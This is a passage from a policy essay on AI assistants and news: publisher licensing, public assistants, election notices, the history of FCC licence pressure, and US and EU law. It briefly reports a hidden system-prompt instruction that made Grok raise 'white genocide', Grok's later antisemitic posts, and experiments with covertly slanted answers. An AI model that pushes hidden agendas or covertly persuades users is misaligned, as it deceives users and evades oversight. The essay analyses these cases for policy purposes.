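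They are worried because an assistant can satisfy readers who would otherwise have visited the site. IPPR reports that people are almost half as likely to click on a news link in Google when an AI Overview is present. In its own test, 61 of the 100 news queries produced an overview. If clicks halved on those queries and stayed the same on the rest, the share of clicks left would be:

*0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70*

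A news site would then lose about 30 percent of its visits from Google, assuming that every query normally brings the same number of clicks and that the overview causes the whole difference. The overview may cause only part of it, because Google may show overviews more often for simple questions, which would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

Publishers expect search traffic to fall by 43 percent over three years, though they have an interest in making the problem look serious. Better figures should become available, because the CMA now requires Google to tell publishers how many people see and click on their content in its AI search features.

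A newspaper that loses visits loses advertising and subscriptions. The BBC's British news service carries no advertising, but it may lose public support. People who use BBC news are much more likely to think that public service news is good for the country, and someone who reads the BBC's reporting inside ChatGPT may not realise they are using it. The BBC needs that support, as its licence fee income fell by more than a quarter in real terms between 2015 and 2025, partly because fewer households hold a licence.

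Many commercial publishers are choosing to license their content to AI companies. In October 2026, CNN signed a multiyear deal with Google (Sicurella, 2026, *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*). Reach, a large British and Irish newspaper group, signed one the same month (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*). In June, Brooker (2026) had reported that Google accepted it needed a "new value exchange" with publishers.

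*The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) compares the British deals to the game of that name, in which each player does better by giving in, whatever the others do, although all would do better if they held out together. If a newspaper refuses to sell, the assistant may use a rival's report of the same event. The right to opt out therefore helps most with reporting that nobody else has, such as an investigation or coverage of a local court.

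Licensing also tends to favour publishers that are already large. Small and local outlets mostly lack the lawyers and bargaining power to get a deal, according to *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026), a background paper for a group of governments. IPPR wants collective licences, under which many publishers negotiate together. Another option is a levy on AI companies to fund journalism. The money could reach outlets that no company would bother to negotiate with, but somebody would have to divide it, and a government could use that power to reward friendly newspapers.

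There is a good case for letting AI assistants use public broadcasters' news free of charge, because the public has already paid for it. But if the BBC gave its news away, AI companies would have less reason to pay other publishers, and newspapers would complain, with some justification, that public money was undercutting them. If the BBC withheld its news, people who ask ChatGPT about current events wouldn't get its reporting. A reasonable compromise would be to require public broadcasters to offer their news on standard terms, including credit, links and a price in line with what other publishers get. The BBC could spend the income on more reporting.

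### A public assistant

Governments could also provide an assistant themselves, or pay an independent organization to do it. The most ambitious version would start with a public model such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The developers published the model with its training data and code, so outsiders can inspect how they made it. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models of the time. The developers also excluded from its training data websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, which is fair to publishers but means the model learned less from the news.

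A public assistant doesn't need its own model, though. Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services by retrieving official guidance and having a language model write a reply from it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots, an average of fewer than three each. The service launched in the government's app in May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Its developers say tests showed that it saves people time.

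Official guidance is the right source for questions about visas or tax, but a poor one for judging whether the visa policy is working. An assistant for news would need editors who are independent of ministers, which is why IPPR wants the government to fund a service led by the BBC. The BBC's public trials have been much more cautious. When it began testing AI summaries of its articles in 2025, journalists checked each one before publication, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). Journalists couldn't check every answer from a BBC assistant, so the BBC would have to accept some errors that it now tries to catch.

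An assistant that personalises news might also reduce the information people have in common. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee behind *The future of news* that too much personalisation could undermine the shared experiences public broadcasters are supposed to provide. An assistant could limit this risk by adjusting the length and difficulty of its answers for each user while keeping the main facts and sources the same.

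Strong public broadcasters may have raised the standard of commercial news because the two competed for the same viewers. The BBC could do this because it had a huge audience, but a public assistant would start with almost no users. If only a few thousand people preferred it, OpenAI would be unlikely to change ChatGPT in response.

A competition rule might help a public assistant find users. The CMA has proposed that Google show people a screen for choosing a search service. According to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026), the screen would have 12 places and be open to AI assistants, and users could not skip it in Chrome on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices. The CMA published the responses to its proposal in October and was still analysing them (*Google’s general search services*, 2026). If the plan goes ahead and a public assistant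 qualifies, people will at least see its name, though most would probably still pick a service they already know.

Public broadcasters have had more success by publicising mistakes. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained that they had attributed false stories to it. Public broadcasters have also published tests of the main assistants, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a good answer to a news question and lists the ways answers fail. Such work costs much less than running an assistant and can influence products people already use. Apple's case was unusually clear, however, because its errors appeared under the BBC's name. A company might respond less readily to a finding that its answers often lack context.

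The main reason to fund a public assistant is therefore to give people an alternative if private assistants become slanted or start charging for reliable answers. Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely those failures are and whether enough people would switch. Low use of the public service in normal times would suggest that too few people would.

### The same notice for everyone

All the measures so far depend on users asking about public affairs, but a default notice would also reach those who don't. In the weeks before an election, every assistant in the country could show its users the election date, the registration deadline and a link to the official list of candidates, even if they had only asked for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet.

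Companies have done part of this voluntarily. Before the 2024 American election, for example, when people asked ChatGPT how to vote, it referred them to a website run by state election officials. But this only helped people who already knew there was an election. A notice shown to every user would work more like the evening news, which reached viewers who were waiting for a comedy. It would also give users the same information regardless of their politics or history.

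A balance rule affects what an assistant writes about a dispute, so someone has to decide which views to include. A notice appears outside the conversation, and if it contains only dates, places and names, there is no other side to present. A tester can also check it easily by opening the assistant. The notice increases shared exposure and perhaps a little shared knowledge, but it doesn't expose people to opposing views.

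Emergencies are a harder case. After a 17-year-old boy killed three girls in Southport in July 2024, false claims about his identity spread online and riots followed in several British towns. The government cites those riots as a reason to make trustworthy news prominent on social media. Assistants could have shown a notice with the police statement that the name people were sharing was wrong. But officials often know little in the first hours of a crisis, and they sometimes have reasons to hide what they know. If a notice had turned out to be false, it would have misled all the assistants' users at once.

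The main danger is state influence, because a government that can show every user a notice about polling dates may use the same power for other messages. It might, for instance, present an announcement of a new benefit as public information a month before an election. The law could prevent this by limiting notices to a short list of purposes and giving an electoral commission, not ministers, control over election notices. Each notice should name its author, and the publisher should keep a public archive of all notices.

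People may also ignore the notices, much as many of Velez and colleagues' participants never took up the topics suggested on the home page. A notice can inform people without starting a conversation, but people learn to ignore banners, particularly when they see the same one every day. A few notices a year would probably get more attention than a daily headline, but they would cover much less of public life than a newscast did. A company could test this cheaply by showing the notice to a random half of its users and asking both halves when the election is.

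## Who enforces: licences, political pressure and the law on assistants

Any of these duties would need someone to enforce it. In American broadcasting that was the FCC, which could refuse to renew a station's licence. Citizens used licence renewal to remove a segregationist broadcaster in Mississippi, and governments have used it to frighten their critics. AI assistants need no licence, so a government that wanted to regulate them would need other leverage, which officials might abuse in the same way.

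### Why a rare penalty changed programmes

A broadcast licence lasted three years in the 1960s and now lasts eight. The FCC almost always renews licences, and it must do so if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe this standard in *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels*, a filing on behalf of former FCC officials from both parties.

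A small chance of refusal can still affect what a station broadcasts, because the licence is a large part of what the station is worth. An owner deciding whether to air a contentious programme might reason like this:

*expected cost = added chance of losing the licence × value of the station + cost of defending it*

An invented example shows why the FCC could influence stations without refusing a licence. Suppose a station is worth $300 million, and showing a programme adds a one in 1,000 chance of losing the licence and $100,000 in legal fees. The expected cost is $400,000. If the programme would earn only $50,000 more than a repeat, the owner has a good reason to show the repeat.

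The FCC's policy against news distortion works in a similar way. It survived the repeal of the fairness doctrine and covers deliberate falsification of a significant event. Complainants must prove the falsification with evidence from outside the broadcast. According to Goodman and colleagues, the FCC found violations in eight cases between 1969 and 2019, only one of them after 1982. Most stations had little reason to fear a finding, but an investigation could still be expensive.

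### WLBT: citizens against a station

WLBT was the station in Jackson, Mississippi, that interrupted network coverage of civil rights. About 45 percent of the people in its main service area were Black. In March 1964 Everett Parker, who ran the United Church of Christ's communications office, had volunteers secretly monitor a week of the station's programmes. The church and two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, then asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's licence.

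The FCC would not give them a hearing. At the time it heard only people with a financial stake in a licence or a complaint about signal interference. It criticised WLBT but renewed the licence for a year. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that listeners could take part too. Warren Burger, who later wrote the *Tornillo* decision, reasoned in the court's opinion that the FCC could not monitor every station itself, and that listeners were the people broadcasting was supposed to serve.

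The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence again in 1968. Burger issued his second opinion days before he became chief justice in June 1969. In it he accused the hearing examiner of a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee" and cancelled the renewal. A non-profit group took over the station in 1971 and soon appointed William Dilday as general manager, one of the first Black people to hold that job in American television.

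It took seven years and two appeals to remove a broadcaster that had treated almost half its audience with contempt. A fairness complaint would probably have won those viewers some free airtime and left the same people in charge. The case also gave citizens elsewhere more bargaining power. In 1969 local groups withdrew their challenge to a Texarkana station's licence after it agreed to changes that included hiring at least two Black reporters.

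### Governments against critics

The Democratic Party's complaint campaign against right-wing radio in the early 1960s relied on the same fear. Its organisers had friends in government. In December 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum suggesting ways to use the tax authorities and the FCC against the far right. The tax authorities later audited right-wing groups and in 1966 revoked the tax exemption of Billy James Hargis's organisation.

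The Nixon White House was blunter. In October 1969 an aide, Jeb Magruder, noted that the president had asked for action against unfair coverage 21 times in about a month. Magruder thought separate complaints achieved little, and proposed using the FCC, antitrust law and the tax authorities instead. In September 1972, as the *Washington Post* reported on Watergate, Nixon said on tape that the paper's owner would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences.

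Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's political allies had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but its share price fell by roughly half, and Katharine Graham, who ran it, later wrote that the defence cost more than $1 million. In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, the head of Nixon's telecommunications office, proposed longer licences and better protection at renewal, but said that local stations should answer for bias in network news. This gave station owners a reason to police the networks, which could not reach the whole country without them.

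### How much speech was lost

Officials in both periods left good records of what they wanted, but their success is much harder to measure. In *The Radio Right* (2020), the historian Paul Matzko treats the 1960s campaign as one of the most effective acts of government censorship in modern America. The media historian Heather Hendershot also links the fairness doctrine to the decline of these broadcasters, but mainstream conservatives were also keeping their distance from them, and Barry Goldwater's heavy defeat in 1964 had discouraged the movement.

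The campaign won 1,678 hours of free replies. A fifteen-minute programme that runs every weekday fills 65 hours a year, so if about 26 stations each dropped one for a year, they would remove as much airtime. The best-known right-wing hosts were on hundreds of stations. If most of Hargis's stations dropped him because of the campaign, it probably removed more airtime than it added. But nobody has compared these stations with similar ones that received no letters, so some might have dropped him anyway.

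The clearest losses under Nixon were at CBS. In October 1972 it broadcast a long report on Watergate and planned a second of similar length. After the White House aide Charles Colson complained to the network's chairman, William Paley, CBS cut the second report from about 14 minutes to 8. In June 1973 Paley also stopped CBS correspondents from analysing presidential speeches immediately afterwards, a policy he reversed five months later. CBS denied giving in to pressure. The *Post* continued its reporting, although it had a great deal to lose.

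These losses are small compared with the effort that went into causing them, but they are only the ones someone noticed, since a story that an editor never assigned leaves no record.

### ABC's eight stations

In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, got ABC to suspend Jimmy Kimmel's programme for almost a week with one interview and without issuing an order. Kimmel, a comedian, had made remarks on air about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard ..." and added that there would be more work for the FCC if companies did not act on Kimmel, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The same day Nexstar, a station group that needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion takeover, said its ABC stations would stop showing the programme. ABC then suspended it.

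The dispute resumed on 23 April 2026, when Kimmel joked about President Trump and the first lady. On 27 April both called for ABC to remove him. The next day the FCC gave all eight stations that ABC owns thirty days to apply to renew their licences, which were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. Goodman and colleagues point out that the FCC had last demanded an early application in 1972. Andrew Schwartzman, who had defended the fairness doctrine in the 1980s, was among the lawyers who signed their filing.

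The FCC said it needed the renewal applications to investigate whether diversity programmes at Disney, ABC's owner, involved illegal discrimination. In a letter to a member of Congress, it said it had a responsibility to enforce its employment rules. Those rules do apply to broadcasters, but the renewal form does not ask about employment, and Disney was already answering the FCC's questions. ABC's New York station, WABC-TV, objected that the FCC had never said when diversity programmes break its rules, and wrote that "a licensee cannot comply with a standard that is announced nowhere." TechFreedom (2026) likewise argued that the FCC must give fair notice of a rule before refusing a broadcaster a licence for breaking it.

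Two conservative groups, the Center for American Rights and the Media Research Center, used the right that listeners had won in the WLBT case to ask the FCC to refuse licence renewal because of bias. Their evidence included ABC's choice of words and the time it had given to subjects such as pandemic relief fraud. Their complaint was much weaker than that of WLBT's viewers, but the difference is one of degree. Both petitions asked the FCC to judge programmes, and anyone who is glad that WLBT lost its licence has to accept that the FCC needs some power to do so.

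According to ABC's complaint, the review began to affect its decisions in July. ABC did not broadcast a prime-time speech by Trump on 16 July. It did stream the speech online, but says it did so only because it feared retaliation. During the speech Trump said ABC and NBC should lose their licences for not showing it. Carr then said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review. This damaged the FCC's case, because a decision about a speech has nothing to do with employment discrimination.

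Disney and ABC sued on 18 August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the review. She found that the network was likely to prove that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech, and called this "not a close case". She noted that the order had come the day after Trump's criticism, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders" (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). ABC had to show only that the proceedings could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", not that the FCC would take its licences (quoted in Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026).

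The ruling has limits. It is preliminary, and AliKhan refused a wider order against any formal or informal threats because ABC had not said what other threats it expected, according to Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). It also came three weeks after the midterm elections and seven months into the review.

Carr said the FCC would appeal, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026), but it had apparently not done so by early December. One likely ground for appeal is jurisdiction, because the government argued that Congress lets only the appeals courts review FCC orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. If that argument succeeds, a broadcaster might have to go through the whole FCC review before it could challenge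 the review in court.

Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency a paper tiger whose threats fail against anyone willing to fight. Disney could afford to fight, but a company with a single station in a small city might not be able to, and it would know that the FCC could demand its licence application too.

### What American law would allow for assistants

A licence for AI assistants would give officials the same power over their answers, with a weaker justification. Assistants use no public frequencies, so *Red Lion* would give little support to a government that wanted to require balance, and *Tornillo* would be a serious obstacle.

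The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) makes that obstacle larger. Florida and Texas had restricted how big social media platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because legislators thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated the selection of posts for a main feed as an editorial choice, much like a newspaper's. She wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". A law requiring AI assistants to include contrasting views in political answers would be very nearly an attempt to decide that balance.

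*Moody* did not settle whether an assistant's answers are speech. Kagan's majority opinion did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that content moderation might not be protected if a company let an AI system judge what to remove. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled.

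One side of this dispute argues that speech requires a person who intends to say something, and that nobody at the company has read the answer or means it. The other side points to the developer's choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution show companies deciding in detail how their assistants should treat political disputes. These companies may find it awkward to claim answers as their own speech in one case and deny responsibility for a false answer in another.

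Users have rights of their own, though. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. The decision rested on the recipients' rights, since the foreign senders' rights were doubtful. A court could protect an assistant's answers on the same basis, even if it decided that neither the model nor its developer was speaking.

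**Concentration instead of scarcity.** A government could argue that a few companies now control access to information. The closest precedent is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, a 1990s case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable systems to carry local stations. Most homes had only one cable company, which could cut off a station by refusing to carry it. The Court accepted the rule, in the end by five votes to four, because it applied regardless of what the stations said.

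This argument might support a rule that an assistant must work with rival services or let users move their history to another company. It gives little support to a duty of balance, because that duty depends on content. The comparison with cable is imperfect, since someone who dislikes one assistant can open another in a few seconds. The comparison would be stronger if phones and search engines each came with a single assistant that was hard to replace.

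Disclosure rules are more likely to survive in court, but they can still be struck down. Governments can generally require companies to state plain facts about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, because those reports would have involved contentious opinions. A law that required AI companies to publish their system prompts would probably be safer in court than one that required them to rate their own bias.

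### Government as a customer

The US government has used its own spending as a substitute for a licence. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke" AI tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Contracts must let an agency charge a company for removing its model if the model breaks these terms and the company doesn't fix the problem in the time allowed.

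The order allows companies to comply by disclosing instructions, specifications or test results, and the White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 mostly follows that approach. Agencies must ask for basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more detail about training and bias tests when the use justifies it. The guidance is milder than the order's language suggests, and much of it would be sensible under any administration.

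A government can choose what it buys, and an agency that wants neutral summaries of public comments has good reason to ask for them. But the only example of dogma the order names comes from the president's opponents, so a company might reasonably expect officials to look harder for bias toward that side. Companies also tend to sell versions of the same model to everyone, so if they adjust it to protect a federal contract, the public gets the adjusted answers too.

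States have tried cruder pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots in a test ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the answers might break consumer protection law. Such a ranking is a matter of opinion, and the request shows how an official can use a general law to punish an answer. If the companies had needed licences, he or another official would presumably have used those as a threat too.

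In December 2025 Trump signed another order, intended to stop states from regulating AI in conflicting ways. It told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws. Such a standard could be harmless, but after the ABC case the FCC would be a poor choice to run it.

### What European law requires

EU rules do not require assistants to be politically balanced. The EU's Digital Services Act applies most strictly to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess whether their services endanger elections and civic debate, reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of global turnover.

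Lawmakers wrote this act before ChatGPT existed, so it fits assistants unevenly. AI summaries in Google's search results fall under it because Google Search does. In 2024 the Commission used it to question Microsoft about the risk of false election information from AI features in Bing. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But it is less clear whether the act covers answers that a model writes without searching, since these look less like search results.

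The AI Act fills some of the gap. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and developers of general-purpose models must document how they made them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice that many developers have signed lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. The act also sets strict rules for systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general assistant that happens to give voting advice probably isn't intended for that.

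These duties are mostly procedural. A company has to look for risks, record what it did and let someone check, but officials do not tell it which views to include. That makes it harder to punish a company for a particular answer, though still possible, because "civic debate" is almost as vague as "public interest". The Commission is also a political body that enforces the law itself, so a future Commission could pressure a company by opening an investigation, much as the FCC did.

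### Keeping government at a distance

Several designs would reduce politicians' influence. The table applies each one to the cases above and to the hidden instruction that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in May 2025.

| Design | WLBT | White House pressure on broadcasters | Grok's hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Could have acted much sooner, if its members had wanted to | Would have helped only if the president could not control its members | Could have demanded an explanation and a correction |
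| Published tests | Would have exposed the station, which could have ignored them | Would have given officials no penalty to threaten | Would have caught it if they ran daily |
| Outside auditors | Would have produced good evidence, from a firm the station paid | Would have given officials little leverage, unless they chose the auditor | Would probably have missed a change that lasted hours |
| Disclosure duties | Would have made the station list the network items it cut | Would have exposed the pressure if officials also had to disclose it | Would have let outsiders read the instruction |
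| Self-regulation | Would probably have done nothing | Would have given officials one more body to lean on | Would have depended on xAI |

A regulator's independence depends on who appoints its members. The FCC was meant to be partly independent of the president. Its members serve fixed terms, and no more than three of the five can come from one party. But in December 2025 Carr told senators that the FCC was not formally an independent agency, and when ABC sued, only three seats were filled, two of them by Republicans. Ofcom's rules have survived changes of government better, but ministers choose its chair, and a governing party can fill a regulator with its supporters, as happened in Hungary.

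Publishing test results requires the least power of any way to enforce the rules. Parker's week of monitoring in Jackson was one such test, and WLBT ignored the results until a court threatened its licence. Developers of assistants may be more sensitive to published results, since they compete for users and publish their own scores. After testing chatbots' voting advice, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to rely on it. The warning informed voters without ordering any company to change an answer. But someone has to pay for the tests, and a body that depends on an annual grant may hesitate to criticise a company the government likes.

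Auditors can see things that outside testers cannot, such as training instructions and internal complaints. But under the Digital Services Act, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. A public body could instead assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms.

Disclosure worked fairly well in Grok's case, although it came late. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the episode in May. When Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, outsiders could see that the company had recently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so they could identify a probable cause within hours. But they could not have predicted the posts from the instruction, which looks fairly harmless on its own.

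Informal government pressure can shape a code that is officially voluntary. In the mid-1970s the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, urged the networks to keep sex and violence out of early evening television, and the broadcasters' trade association then added a "family viewing" rule to its voluntary code. In 1976 a federal judge found that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by pressing for the rule. An appeals court later set the decision aside on procedural grounds. If AI companies wrote a code under threat of legislation, it might likewise be a product of government pressure.

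The ABC case suggests that some safeguards matter more than which of these designs a country chooses. The FCC could pick its target, start the review when it liked, apply a vague standard and threaten the whole business. In a safer system, a body with no power to punish would test every large assistant on the same dates with the same published method. Penalties would apply only to specific failures, such as refusing to disclose a system prompt, and a court would have to approve them. No official could shut down an assistant because of its political answers. Such a system would have frustrated WLBT's viewers, because it would have left the station's owner in place.

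### The case for having no rule

The history of licence renewal, taken alone, might be a reason for government to stay out entirely. Officials of both parties used a vague standard against their critics, and the FCC resisted the challenge that most deserved to succeed. Officials could do more damage with assistants, because users are less likely to notice a changed answer than viewers are to notice a missing programme.

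The need for a rule is also unproven. Users can switch assistants easily, and developers already compete on tests of even-handedness. In the best experiment on covert persuasion, eight weeks of slanted answers hardly changed people's opinions. If an assistant defames someone or a company lies about its product, existing law may provide a remedy. A rule written now might suit the assistants of 2026 but make little sense for whatever replaces them.

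These arguments are strong against a duty of balance backed by penalties, but weaker against tests and disclosure, which help users choose and give officials little to use as a threat. Competition also failed WLBT's Black viewers, who could change channels but could not make a white-owned station serve them. People who speak a minority language or support a small party may be in a similar position if no developer earns much by serving them well.

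Politicians would also interfere if there were no rule. Bailey wrote his letters without any law on assistants, and Nexstar gave in when it wanted approval for a merger. AI companies want government contracts, permits for data centres and favourable export rules, so officials have many ways to pressure them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing other people's speech. But a company has to go to court to enforce that right, and it may prefer to change the system prompt. A law requiring officials to publish any request to change an assistant's political answers would help, and it would place no duty on the companies.
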